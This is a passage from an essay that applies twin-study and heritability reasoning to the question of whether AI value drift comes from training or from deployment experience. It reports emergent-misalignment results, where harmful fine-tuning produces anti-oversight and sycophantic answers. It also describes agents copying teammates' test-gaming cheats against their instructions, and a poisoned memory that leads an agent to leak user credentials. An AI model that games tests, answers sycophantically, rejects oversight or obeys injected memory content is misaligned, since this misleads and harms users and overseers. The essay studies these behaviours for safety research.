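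We can draw rough norms of reaction by adding each model's average change to its starting rate. "Anti-human" answers reject human oversight or favour AI taking power, and "sycophantic" answers tell users what they want to hear.

| Model | Anti-human: before, after | Sycophantic: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0%, 46% | 20%, 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0%, 35% | 19%, 29% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1%, 26% | 48%, 48% |
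| Gemma-4-31B | 0%, 7% | 6%, 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0%, 0% | 11%, 11% |

For anti-human answers, the lines start at almost the same point and then spread apart, so a test before the harmful training would not have shown which models were susceptible. For sycophancy, some of the lines cross. Gemma-3-4B started as by far the most sycophantic model and barely changed, while Ministral started much lower and overtook it.

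Susceptibility seems to be partly a general feature of a model. When Domingues and colleagues ranked the models by susceptibility to each dataset, the average correlation between rankings was 0.80. But the rankings for maths and medical data correlated at only 0.33, so the model most at risk from one dataset was not always most at risk from another.

Some of these differences may not be differences in values. Ministral also lost about 7 percentage points on tests of ability, which may account for some of its bad answers. Qwen3.8 may have seemed unaffected because of the training method. The researchers adjusted only a limited set of added weights, and because of the model's unusual design, these left an important part of most layers untouched, so Qwen3.8 may have received less of the training than the other models. The researchers also trained each model only once on each dataset, so they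 can't say how much the results would vary by chance.

There is also no simple rule for which models are at risk. Schreiber and Goldstein found larger effects in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 for insecure code, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. The two results are compatible, because insecure code had consistent effects only in models with more than 200 billion weights, and Domingues and colleagues tested no model with more than 70 billion.

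### Changing the format or the pretraining

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested a different kind of framing from the one Betley and colleagues had studied. They kept the harmful content but changed its format, for instance turning bad medical advice into computer functions that returned the same advice, or insecure code into a conversation about code. The rate of misaligned answers fell in every model and dataset they tested, by an average of 52.5%. "Training on bad medical advice" therefore describes more than one environment, just as "growing up in a poor family" does.

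Li and colleagues could partly predict the damage before any harmful training. They measured how far the original model's internal representation of each test question was from its representations of the training examples. Questions closer to the training examples later received more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal state before the harmful training to predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in safety scores across questions. Both methods predict which questions a model will answer badly, but not which of two models will change more.

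To find out what makes one model more susceptible than another, researchers need to change one feature of the model at a time. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports such an experiment on small models and artificial tasks. The researchers varied how much of the pretraining data contained the "misaligned" way of doing each task, gave all the models the same alignment training, and then trained them to misbehave in a narrow area. For an easy task, the pretraining mix made little difference to how widely the misbehaviour spread. For a harder one, the misbehaviour seemed to spread widely only if the model had seen the misaligned version in pretraining. It is not yet clear whether this holds for models that learn from ordinary text.

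## How interactions and chosen environments get counted as disposition

The experiments on harmful training data gave every model the same experience, so any difference in the results had to come from the models or from chance. Twin researchers don't control experience this way. If the effect of a home depends on a child's genes, the twin formulas include this interaction in heritability.

### Where the twin formulas put an interaction

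We can treat an interaction between genes and the shared environment as the product of a child's genetic score and home score, both measured from the average. This product is the extra effect of that home on that child. Let I be the share of the trait's variance that comes from it.

Twins who grow up together have the same home score. Identical twins also have the same genetic score, so their products are equal. Fraternal twins' genetic scores correlate 0.5, so their products correlate 0.5 too. This gives

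$$r_{MZ} = A + C + I \qquad\qquad r_{DZ} = \tfrac{1}{2}A + C + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

Doubling the difference between identical and fraternal twins' correlations gives A + I, where A is the genetic variance and I is the variance from the interaction between genes and the shared environment. The formula therefore attributes the whole interaction to genes and leaves C, the shared-environment estimate, unchanged. Shaun Purcell published this result in 2002, and the teaching slides *Unmodeled GxE and rGE* go through the algebra. An interaction between genes and the nonshared environment is counted in E, the nonshared-environment estimate, because twins' nonshared experiences are unrelated and so the interaction's effects don't correlate, even in identical twins.

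Gusev checked the result with a simulation in *Gene-environment interactions*. He started with a trait that was 20% genetic and 10% shared environment, then added interactions that each explained 5% of the variance. The twin estimate of heritability rose with each added interaction, while an estimate from unrelated people did not. Five such interactions would raise the twin estimate from 20% to 45%, according to Purcell's formula.

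Gusev gives a more concrete example in *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. Suppose children develop a peanut allergy only if they carry a certain mutation and grow up in a home without early exposure to peanuts. If 2% of people carry the mutation and half of homes avoid peanuts, the mutation explains 49.5% of the variance on its own, the home explains 1%, and their interaction explains the other 49.5%. A twin study would estimate heritability at 99%, although feeding every child peanuts early would prevent the allergy.

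Gusev thinks interactions like this, together with some violation of the equal-environments assumption, could explain why twin estimates are higher than DNA-based ones. The blog's author raises several objections, the best of which concerns adoption. A birth parent and an adopted child live in different homes, so an interaction with the home shouldn't make them alike. Adoption studies should therefore give much lower heritabilities than twin studies, but he says the two give similar ones.

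He also argues that if homes mattered this much, twin studies should find large effects of the shared environment. The allergy example shows that the studies may not find them, but only because the mutation is rare. If half of people carried it, the home would explain a third of the variance by itself, and twin studies would detect that.

He also objects that genetic scores should predict better within families, where everyone has the same home. This seems mistaken, because a study of many sibling pairs averages over many homes, just as a study of strangers does.

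Interactions therefore probably explain part of the gap, but perhaps not most of it. The largest interactions in Gusev's essay come from a study that combined 42 measures of behaviour and lifestyle. For pulse pressure, interactions explained 13% of the variance, compared with 23% for the direct effects of genes. But twins differ in many of these habits, and only interactions with the environment they share would inflate a twin estimate.

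### Copies that share an operator

The same confusion can arise with AI models. If all copies of a checkpoint run under one operator, they may be alike because of their training, the operator, or how that checkpoint responds to that operator. To separate these causes, a company needs to run every checkpoint under every operator, with at least two copies in each combination. The invented figures below show how many points each copy loses on a value test.

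| | Operator 1 | Operator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 8 and 12 | 28 and 32 |
| Checkpoint B | 4 and 8 | 8 and 12 |

The average loss is 14 points overall. Checkpoint A's average is 20 and B's is 8, each 6 points away from 14, so the variance between checkpoints is 36. The operators' averages are 8 and 20, so the variance between operators is also 36. If the two effects were additive, A would lose 14 + 6 + 6 = 26 points under operator 2, but it loses 30 on average. Every combination differs from its additive prediction by 4 points, so the interaction adds 16 to the variance. Copies in the same combination differ from their average by 2 points, so chance adds another 4.

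The total variance is 92. The checkpoint and the operator each account for 39% of it, their interaction for 17% and chance for 4%. But two copies of one checkpoint under one operator would correlate 0.96, because they share everything except chance. A company that looked only at such pairs might conclude that training caused almost all value change.

The company needs to run both checkpoints under both operators, with more than one copy in each combination. If checkpoint A ran only under operator 1 and B only under operator 2, both would lose 10 points on average, and the company would see no difference between them. If the operators were swapped, A would lose 24 points more than B. With only one copy in each combination, the company couldn't distinguish the interaction from chance. A real study would also need many more than two operators, because two may not represent the company's customers.

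### Environments that depend on genes

Interaction concerns what an environment does to different people. Genes can also affect which environment people are in, which geneticists call gene-environment correlation. Stenberg (2013), in *Interpreting estimates of heritability*, describes three kinds:

- **Passive:** Parents provide both genes and a home. Intelligent parents, for instance, may raise their children in an intellectual environment.
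- **Evoked:** Other people respond to a child's traits, as when parents become stricter with a strong-willed child.
- **Chosen:** People seek out environments that suit them. If genes make someone more likely to smoke, and smoking causes lung cancer, a twin study will count the extra cancer risk as heritable.

In twin studies, passive gene-environment correlation adds to the shared-environment estimate (C), because both kinds of twins share their parents' home, so it makes both more alike by the same amount. Evoked and chosen environments add to the genetic estimate (A), because they depend on a person's own genes, so identical twins tend to end up in more similar ones than fraternal twins do.

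In 2018 geneticists found a way to look for passive correlation directly. Each parent passes on only half of their DNA to a child. *Social Background Effects on Educational Outcomes* explains that if the half a child did not inherit still predicts the child's outcomes, it must affect them through the environment. *Intergenerational effects of parental educational attainment on parenting and childhood educational outcomes* reports that Kong and colleagues (2018) found such an effect in Iceland. They calculated a polygenic score for education from the variants that parents had not passed on, and its association with the children's education was 30% as strong as that of the children's own score.

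The variants that children inherit presumably affect the home in the same way as those they don't inherit. If so, about 30% of the association between children's own scores and their education comes from the home, and the other 70% is direct.

But the 30% may not all be due to parenting. *Examining the role of common variants in rare neurodevelopmental conditions* notes that other researchers have contested such estimates, because population stratification and parents' choice of partners could also produce them. If educated people marry each other, the variants a mother doesn't pass on will predict the ones the father does, even if neither parent affects the home environment.

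Models of whole families also leave heritability uncertain. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* describes two models of education in the same German families that fitted the data equally well. One estimated heritability at 51%, while the other estimated it at 36% and attributed more of the resemblance between relatives to what parents pass on through the home.

All three kinds have counterparts in AI. A developer that supplies both a model and its default system prompt is like a parent who provides both genes and a home. If the developer's models behave cautiously, either their training or the prompt could be the cause. The company could borrow Kong's approach and give the prompt to other developers' models. If those models also became more cautious, the company's training couldn't be the reason, since it didn't train them.

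Evoked experience arises when users treat a model according to its reputation or manners. Chosen experience arises when agents pick their own tasks, decide what to read, and write their own memory.

Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a possible case of this, in which agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a shared message board. The agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so comparing agents that used it with agents that didn't may overstate the board's effect on cheating.

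### Small differences that grow

If people choose environments that suit them, and those environments then change them, a small initial difference can become a large one. *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects* (Dickens and Flynn, 2001) uses basketball as its main example. A child whose genes make her slightly taller and quicker than average plays a little better, so she enjoys the game and practises more. She improves, makes the school team, gets coaching and improves again.

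Suppose this child's genes give her a lasting advantage of 1 point. Each season she also gains 0.75 points from practice for every point she was above average the season before. Another child has average genes but gets 1 point from a good coach who leaves after one season. Both children gain from practice at the same rate.

| Points above average | Season 1 | Season 2 | Season 3 | Season 4 | Eventually |
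|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting genetic advantage | 1.00 | 1.75 | 2.31 | 2.73 | 4.00 |
| One season of coaching | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

If each point of skill adds *k* points in the next season, a lasting advantage grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *k*), which is 4 in this example, while a temporary advantage fades because nothing renews it.

This feedback greatly raises heritability. Suppose the direct effects of genes have a variance of 1 across all children, and each season's luck has a variance of 7. Without feedback, genes would explain 12.5% of the variance in skill. With feedback, genetic differences become four times as large, so their variance rises to 16. The effects of luck carry over from earlier seasons, so their variance rises to 7/(1 − 0.75²), which is also 16. A twin study would now attribute 50% of the variance to genes, although most of that 50% comes through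 practice.

Flynn and Dickens proposed the model to explain how IQ could be highly heritable and still rise by 9 to 20 points in a generation. A lasting environmental improvement, such as better schooling for everyone, is multiplied in the same way as a genetic advantage. In the basketball example, a lasting improvement of 1 point for all children would eventually raise every child's skill by 4 points. The model would also explain why the benefits of enrichment programmes tend to fade after children leave them. But it shows only that high heritability and large environmental effects are compatible, and Flynn and Dickens offer their list of possible causes of the IQ gains very tentatively.

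*What is g?* (Dickens, 2007) extends the model to several abilities at once. Suppose height and hand-eye coordination are unrelated in small children. Either one makes a child more likely to play basketball, and playing improves shooting, passing and dribbling together. In teenagers these skills will then correlate strongly, even though no single physical trait underlies all of them. Dickens argues that general intelligence could arise in the same way. If so, when AI agents' honesty, caution and obedience decline together, we should not assume that one underlying flaw is the cause, because the agents may have entered a kind of work that erodes all three.

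### Whether chosen experience is part of disposition

Suppose an agent's notes work like practice in the basketball example. Checkpoint A is 1 point more inclined to take shortcuts than checkpoint B. A writes notes that favour shortcuts, reads them and takes more shortcuts, until the gap between the checkpoints is 4 points. We could attribute all 4 points to training, or only the initial 1 point.

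Geneticists have had the same argument about heritability, which by convention includes the effects of environments that people's genes led them into. The economist Arthur Goldberger objected in 1979 that this convention conflicts with the usual definition of a genotype's effect. According to Stenberg, Goldberger held that the effect should be averaged over all available environments, not just the ones that people with that genotype currently experience. On his definition, genes that lead people to smoke would count as raising the risk of lung cancer only as much as they raised it among people with the same smoking habits.

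Stenberg mainly asks researchers to state which effects they include, and this seems the right response. An AI company needs both figures. If customers will let their agents write notes, the 4-point gap better predicts what will happen after release. But the company also needs to know that 3 of those points depend on the notes, because it can remove that part of the gap without retraining anything. The 4-point figure is also less stable, since it changes whenever an operator restricts what agents may write or choose.

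How the company assigns experience determines which of these it measures.

| What the company does | What the difference between checkpoints includes |
|---|---|
| Lets each agent choose its tasks and write its notes | The direct effect of training, plus the effects of experiences each checkpoint seeks out or provokes |
| Assigns tasks and notes at random | The effect of training, averaged over the experiences the company assigns |
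| Gives every agent the same recorded history | The effect of training in that one history |

In the example with notes, the first method gives 4 points and the other two give 1. The random and recorded versions would also differ if the checkpoints responded differently to different notes.

A company can also use fixed experience to study a single memory. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) saved an agent's state just before it acted and continued from that point twice, with the same checkpoint, tools and random seed. In one run they removed the suspicious content from a single memory. They describe an airline-booking agent with five memories, one of which looked suspicious but was harmless, while another looked routine but contained an attacker's payment address. The agent stopped leaking the user's credentials only when they neutralised the second of these.

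The replay gives strong evidence about what a memory did in a particular situation. But it begins after the agent has acquired its memories, so it can't show whether training made the agent likely to acquire them. To learn that, the company would have to run several checkpoints through the earlier period and let each write its own notes.

### When individuals influence one another

Twins are part of each other's environment and can copy or help each other, which we have ignored so far. Suppose a trait has a heritability of 0.50 and the shared environment has no effect on it, so identical twins correlate 0.50 and fraternal twins 0.25. Now let each twin's score rise by 0.2 points for every point the other twin is above average. The correlations become 0.74 and 0.58, and the twin formulas give a heritability of only 0.33 and a shared environment effect of 0.42.

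The error lies in the categories as well as the formula. When twins influence each other, part of each twin's score comes from the other twin's genes. That influence is environmental for the twin who receives it but genetic in origin, so it has no obvious place in a split between one person's genes and that person's environment.

Flynn and Dickens use the term "social multiplier" for the same process across a whole society. When some players learn to shoot with either hand, others have to learn it to keep up, and the average rises further. Stenberg reports one of their simulations, in which environmental improvements of 0.01 standard deviations a year for 30 years were roughly enough to produce the rise in Dutch IQ scores.

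AI agents can influence one another much more strongly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test.

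When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then avoided the problem with the message board by planting records, so that the agents' own behaviour no longer determined what they saw. Luna cheated 44% of the time with no cheat in the record and 96% of the time with one accepted cheat. The rate rose from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

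Luna cheated much more often in the planted-record experiment even without a cheat to copy, probably because the team instructions included a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

Rejecting a cheat didn't fully stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated as well. Vaid suggests that agents take an "accepted" label as permission, and that they can learn a working method even from a rejected cheat. An honest agent's warning in the team chat helped, but much less once the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents still copied an accepted cheat, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

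We can use Vaid's figures to see why influence breaks any per-agent split. Suppose two agents work in turn and the second reads the first one's submission. If both are Luna, the first cheats 44% of the time. The second then cheats 96% of the time after a cheat and 44% of the time otherwise, or about 67% overall. If Opus 5.5 goes first and stays honest, the second agent's rate is 44%. (This ignores any effect of seeing honest work.)

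The difference of 23 percentage points comes from the first agent's training but appears in the second agent's behaviour. A per-agent analysis would attribute it to the second agent's deployment experience. That would be misleading, because the company could remove the difference by replacing the first agent. It could also do so by replacing the second agent with Opus 5.5, which ignored other agents' cheats. The difference therefore depends on both agents' training and on the record that connects them.

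The problem grows with the number of agents. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 Luna agents, each with one planted cheater, in which every agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others, although some problems may have led to more cheating than others. Every agent was a copy of the same model, so the checkpoint explained none of the variance in cheating within these networks, even though a network of Opus 5.5 agents would presumably have had almost no cheating.

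The agents' values may not have changed for long. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, 39% cheated if the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had seen an empty record. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat would have lasting effects if it entered a shared memory or a training set.

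A company whose agents work together should therefore experiment on whole teams. It could assign checkpoints to teams at random, replace one member at a time, and measure how the whole team's behaviour changes. It should also use the number of teams, rather than agents, as its sample size, because 256 agents that copy one another provide far less information than 256 independent ones.

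## When "which cause" has no answer

In Vaid's teams, one agent's cheating depended partly on another agent's training. A company can have a similar difficulty with an agent that works alone. Even if it knows exactly how the agent would have behaved with a different checkpoint, with a different history, and with both, it may be unable to say how much of the agent's change came from the checkpoint and how much from the history. Lewontin explained why in 1974, and philosophers who write about heritability still tend to start from his argument.

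### Alternative causes and joint causes

Lewontin separates two problems that people often confuse. One is to find out which of two alternative causes was at work. Some people have a disorder because they inherited two copies of a rare harmful gene, while others have it because of their environment and many ordinary genetic variants. A geneticist may be able to sort patients into these two groups, which is worth doing because the treatment and the risk to future children may differ.

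AI companies sometimes face a problem of this kind. If an agent sends out a customer's password, an attacker may have planted an instruction in its email, or somebody may have tampered with its weights. If only one of these happened, investigators can find out which.

The other problem is dividing credit between causes that worked together. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count how many each laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin says, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by measuring the volumes of mortar and bricks. It would be just as absurd to say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes. Everyone has both genes and an environment, so we can't sort people into genetic cases and environmental ones.

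Value change after release usually has causes that interact. An agent's notes have no effect until a model reads them, and a model's readiness to learn bad habits does no harm until it encounters some. We can still ask what difference changing either one would have made. But if that difference depends on the other cause, the answers won't tell us how much of the change to credit to each.

### Four combinations

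Suppose a company has two checkpoints, P and Q, and neither gave any unsafe answers to 100 test questions before release. The company gives some copies of each checkpoint a recorded history of routine work (history X), and gives other copies one that includes months of messages from users who push for bad behaviour (history Y). It then repeats the test. The invented figures below show how many of the 100 answers are unsafe.

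| | History X | History Y |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint P | 0 | 2 |
| Checkpoint Q | 10 | 40 |

The company wants to know why Q with history Y gives 40 more unsafe answers than P with history X. If we switch the checkpoint first, the number rises from 0 to 10, and switching the history then raises it to 40, so we would attribute 10 of the 40 to the checkpoint and 30 to the history. If we switch the history first, the number rises from 0 to 2, and switching the checkpoint then raises it to 40, so we would attribute 38 to the checkpoint and 2 to the history.

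The trained disposition that distinguishes Q from P therefore accounts for either 25% or 95% of the difference, depending on the order in which we add the causes. Training comes before deployment, but that doesn't justify counting the checkpoint first, just as mixing the mortar before others lay the bricks doesn't give a man a smaller share of the credit for the wall.

If we start from the bad outcome and undo one cause at a time, the percentages of harm averted can add up to more than 100%. Replacing checkpoint Q with P reduces the number of unsafe answers from 40 to 2, which averts 95% of the harm. Replacing history Y with X reduces it from 40 to 10, which averts 75%. These add up to 170% because many of the unsafe answers required both checkpoint Q and history Y. If each combination always answers a given question in the same way, at least 28 of the 40 unsafe answers are ones that either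 change alone would have prevented.

Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, argues that such totals are not paradoxical. He defines the effect of a cause as the difference between what happened and what would have happened under a stated alternative, with other conditions held constant. A corn plant that grew to 145 cm would not have grown at all without its genes, or without an environment that could support it. Genes and environment therefore each have an effect of 145 cm, and so do the two together. The separate effects don't need to add up to 145 cm because they are not shares of a fixed total.

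The choice of alternative matters as much as the order. Northcott discusses an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have done so if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot made all the difference compared with nobody shooting, but none compared with Watson shooting. Similarly, if the company would otherwise have released a third checkpoint as susceptible as Q, its decision to release Q made no difference to safety.

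### From causes to variance

Geneticists have generally accepted that they can't divide one person's trait between genes and environment, so they divide the variance in a population instead. Lewontin mainly objects that this replaces the original question with a different one. He calls the result "local" because it depends on how common each genotype and each environment is in that population.

We can see this in two fleets of agents with the same four combinations. In both, the company assigns histories without regard to the checkpoint.

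| Fleet | Share due to checkpoint | Share due to history | Share due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the agents are Q, and 90% have history Y | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| 90% of the agents are Q, and half have history Y | 20% | 73% | 7% |

The variance between two groups is the fraction of agents in one group, times the fraction in the other, times the square of the difference between their averages. In the first fleet, Q averages 37 unsafe answers and P averages 1.8, so the variance between checkpoints is 0.5 × 0.5 × 35.2², or about 310. Agents with history Y average 21 and those with X average 5, so the variance between histories is 0.1 × 0.9 × 16², or about 23.

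Changing only the checkpoint adds 10 unsafe answers and changing only the history adds 2, so we would expect 12 if the two effects simply added. The interaction is the difference between 40 and 12, which is 28. Its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 28², or about 18. The total variance is about 350, and the checkpoint accounts for 310 of that, or 88%.

An analyst who saw only the first fleet would attribute nearly all the differences to training, while one who saw only the second would attribute most of them to experience. Yet P and Q respond to each history in exactly the same way in both fleets. History explains so little in the first fleet partly because few of its agents have history X. Lewontin points out that a cause can have a small variance share either because it has little effect or because it hardly varies, and we can't tell which from the share alone.

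The interaction explains only 5% to 7% of the variance, although 28 of the 40 unsafe answers in the worst case depend on the combination. A company that found such a small share might wrongly conclude that it could ignore interactions.

Making everyone the same on one factor can reduce variation by more or less than that factor's share of the variance. People sometimes assume the two are equal, an interpretation the biologist Lancelot Hogben objected to in a 1930s letter to Ronald Fisher, the statistician who introduced the analysis of variance. *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* (Lu and Bourrat, 2022) illustrates Hogben's point with two plant genotypes in three environments. Heritability is 50%, but giving every plant the first genotype would reduce the variance by 66%, and giving every plant the second would reduce it by 34%.

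Lewontin adds that removing a source of variance can increase the total. If the company gave every agent in the first fleet history Y, the variance would rise from 350 to 361, because the checkpoints differ most under that history. Giving them all history X would instead reduce the variance to 25.

### When the effects do add

Lewontin allows one exception, when the effects of the causes simply add. Suppose Q with history Y gave 12 unsafe answers instead of 40. Switching the checkpoint would then add 10 unsafe answers and switching the history would add 2, in either order. Replacing the checkpoint would avert 83% of the harm and replacing the history would avert the other 17%. The checkpoint's share of the variance would still be 99% in the first fleet and 90% in the second, but the effects would be the same in both, so a company could measure them in one fleet and apply them to the other.

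Researchers often assume that effects add, and Lewontin criticises four reasons for doing so:

- **It is the simplest hypothesis.** He calls this a prejudice, since interactions can dominate in some systems, especially near equilibrium.
- **It is a good first approximation.** This may be true close to the population's average, but it doesn't justify applying the result elsewhere.
- **Studies find only small interactions.** They may have covered too narrow a range of environments.
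- **It suits the argument.** He accuses Arthur Jensen of drawing hypothetical lines for IQ, without evidence, in which better environments never changed the ranking of genotypes.

AI companies have particular reason to be careful. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, the harmful data did not raise every model's rate of "anti-human" answers by the same amount, as it would have if effects had simply added.

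### Can a formula divide the 40?

One proposal is to average each cause's contribution over all possible orders. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised this method in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them. The checkpoint accounts for 10 unsafe answers if we switch it first and 38 if we switch it last, so its Shapley value is 24. The history's Shapley value is the average of 2 and 30, or 16.

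These values add up to 40 and don't favour either cause. They might be a fair way to split a bill for damages between a developer and its customer. But the company can't use them to decide what to do, because neither of the available changes would prevent 24 unsafe answers or 16. Lu and Bourrat make a similar objection to averaging 66% and 34% in their plant example. The average happens to equal the heritability, but it doesn't describe the effect of either intervention.

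Shapley values also depend on how we list the causes. Suppose history Y does harm only because it combines hostile users with a memory that saves what they say. If either is missing, each checkpoint behaves as it does with history X. If we count users and memory as separate causes, there are three causes to put in order, and the checkpoint comes last in a third of the orders instead of half. Its value is then (10 + 10 + 38)/3, or about 19. Its share of the 40 falls from 60% to 48% only because we described the history in more detail.

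A second proposal is to report the interaction separately. Starting from P with history X, changing the checkpoint alone adds 10, changing the history alone adds 2, and changing both adds 28 more than the sum of the two. This is more informative than the Shapley values, but the separate effects still depend on the starting point. Starting from Q with history Y, changing the checkpoint alone removes 38 and changing the history alone removes 30. These effects overlap by 28, so the interaction is the same size as before.

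The calculation is more complicated if the checkpoint also affects which history an agent gets, for instance because one model's manner provokes users. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* describes the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's four-way decomposition for such cases. Suppose P gets history Y in 20% of deployments and Q gets it in 80%. P then gives 0.4 unsafe answers on average and Q gives 34, a difference of 33.6.

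| Source of the difference | Calculation | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Q's effect if every agent had history X | 10 − 0 | 10.0 |
| Interaction with history Y at the rate P meets it | 28 × 0.2 | 5.6 |
| Interaction with the additional exposure to Y that Q causes | 28 × 0.6 | 16.8 |
| Effect that this additional exposure would have even on P | 2 × 0.6 | 1.2 |

The company could use these parts to predict the effects of changes it might make. If it protected every agent from history Y, only the first part of the difference, 10, would remain. If it gave Q the same mix of histories as P, the last two parts would disappear, reducing the difference by 18. It could make these predictions because it knows the results for all four combinations. With records from ordinary use, it would also have to rule out other influences, such as customers who both choose Q and encourage unsafe answers.

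A third proposal is to measure the effects on a different scale, since effects that differ in percentage points may be equal as ratios. But according to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, when both factors affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of these two scales.

We can remove the interaction between P, Q, X and Y by making up a severity scale on which 0, 2, 10 and 40 unsafe answers score 0, 1, 2 and 3. The checkpoint then adds 2 points and the history adds 1, in either order, so the checkpoint accounts for two-thirds of the change. But scores of 0, 1, 9 and 10 would also remove the interaction, and the checkpoint would then account for 90% of the change. With other such scales, its share could be anything from just over half to almost 100%. The result no longer depends on the order, but only because it now depends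 on the scale we choose.

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) discusses the arguments for different scales. A company concerned about harm would naturally count unsafe answers, since they can harm the people who receive them whichever scale is used. History Y leads to 30 more unsafe answers per 100 questions with Q, but only 2 more with P.

Rescaling also can't remove crossing lines, such as those in Lu and Bourrat's example, where plants with the second genotype are taller in two environments and shorter in the third.

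It is better to publish the results for all the combinations. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, describes a table that shows the separate and joint effects of two causes. Its example is a study of contraceptive pills and a genetic mutation, each of which raises the risk of blood clots. Readers can use the table to check for interaction on whichever scale they prefer.

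### The case for heritability

Lewontin ended his paper by urging geneticists to "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities". He accepted that variance analysis could help predict how quickly selection would change a population, but he thought this had little practical importance for humans.

Other philosophers think he went too far. In *Heritability and Causality*, Sesardic (2022; first published 1993) argues that critics greatly exaggerate the difficulties that arise because heritability is local and because genes and environments interact or are correlated. In *Heritability and Etiology*, Egeland (2023) offers a more detailed defence. He agrees that nobody can divide one person's trait between genes and environment, but claims that heritability can still provide evidence about what causes people to differ.

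Egeland bases his argument on how scientists usually identify causes. They concluded that smoking causes cancer because the two are associated, even after accounting for other explanations, and because changing how much people smoke would change how many develop cancer. If a trait is heritable, genetic differences are associated with differences in the trait. If there are no large interactions or correlations between genes and environments, we can also expect changes in the genetic differences to change the variation in the trait. Heritability above zero therefore makes it more likely that genes are among the causes.

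He answers the objection about locality by arguing that a cause can be real even if its effect varies from place to place. We know that eating sugar contributes to diabetes without having tested it in every environment. We also don't need to know the mechanism to identify a cause, since people knew that an extra copy of chromosome 21 lowers IQ long before anyone could explain how. And heritability may carry over to other populations, so we should test whether it does rather than rule it out in advance.

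Egeland is right about this. In both invented fleets, an analyst who found that the checkpoint's share of the variance was above zero could correctly infer that the choice of checkpoint made a difference, without explaining how the checkpoint worked or testing every conceivable history.

The size of the share is much less useful, as we can see by working out what would happen if the company acted on it.

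| | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint's variance share | 88% | 20% |
| Harm averted by replacing every Q with P | 91% | 96% |
| History's variance share | 7% | 73% |
| Harm averted by giving every agent history X | 74% | 60% |

From the first fleet to the second, the checkpoint's variance share falls sharply and the history's rises sharply, yet the benefit of replacing Q rises and the benefit of changing the history falls. A company that chose a remedy for the second fleet by variance share would change the histories and avert 60% of the harm, although replacing Q would avert 96%.

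Defenders can reply that these figures involve an unusually strong interaction. Egeland cites Sesardic's view that small and moderate interactions don't overwhelm the main effects. This is also correct. If Q with history Y gave 15 unsafe answers, the checkpoint would account for 10 of them if switched first and 13 if switched last, most of the total either way. Egeland adds that researchers have found few large, replicable interactions in humans.

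This defence may not work for AI models, because the experiments with harmful training data suggest that strong interactions are not rare in them. A small interaction share also doesn't show that interactions are safe to ignore, so a company has to compare the effects directly.

### What would make heritability causal?

Lu and Bourrat take a position between Lewontin and his critics. They argue that heritability has a clear causal meaning if the effects of genes and environment add, and if genes and environment neither influence each other nor share a cause. Heritability is then the fraction by which the trait's variance would fall if everyone had the same genotype, whichever genotype that was.

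They recommend asking what particular interventions would do, rather than seeking one overall figure, when the effects don't add. In the first fleet, giving every agent checkpoint P would reduce the variance by 99.9%, while giving every agent checkpoint Q would reduce it by 77%. Each figure describes the effect of a change the company could make, though neither is the "true" share. This seems the best way to use the idea of heritability without claiming too much for it.

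The second condition fails when genotypes lead people into particular environments. Lynch and Bourrat (2017), in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, imagine that some children inherit a liking for the musty smell of books. These children spend more time around books, read more, and do better on IQ tests. Lynch and Bourrat would count this advantage as genetic because it began with a genetic difference. They would also count an advantage as genetic if it arose from how other people responded to a child's genes, but not if it arose because parents provided both the genes and the books.

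Under this rule, the checkpoint accounts for all 33.6 extra unsafe answers in the four-way decomposition if Q itself caused its additional exposure to history Y. The rule is consistent and useful for tracing where a problem began. But it doesn't mean the company has to retrain Q, since giving Q the same histories as P would remove more than half of the difference.

### What can still be apportioned

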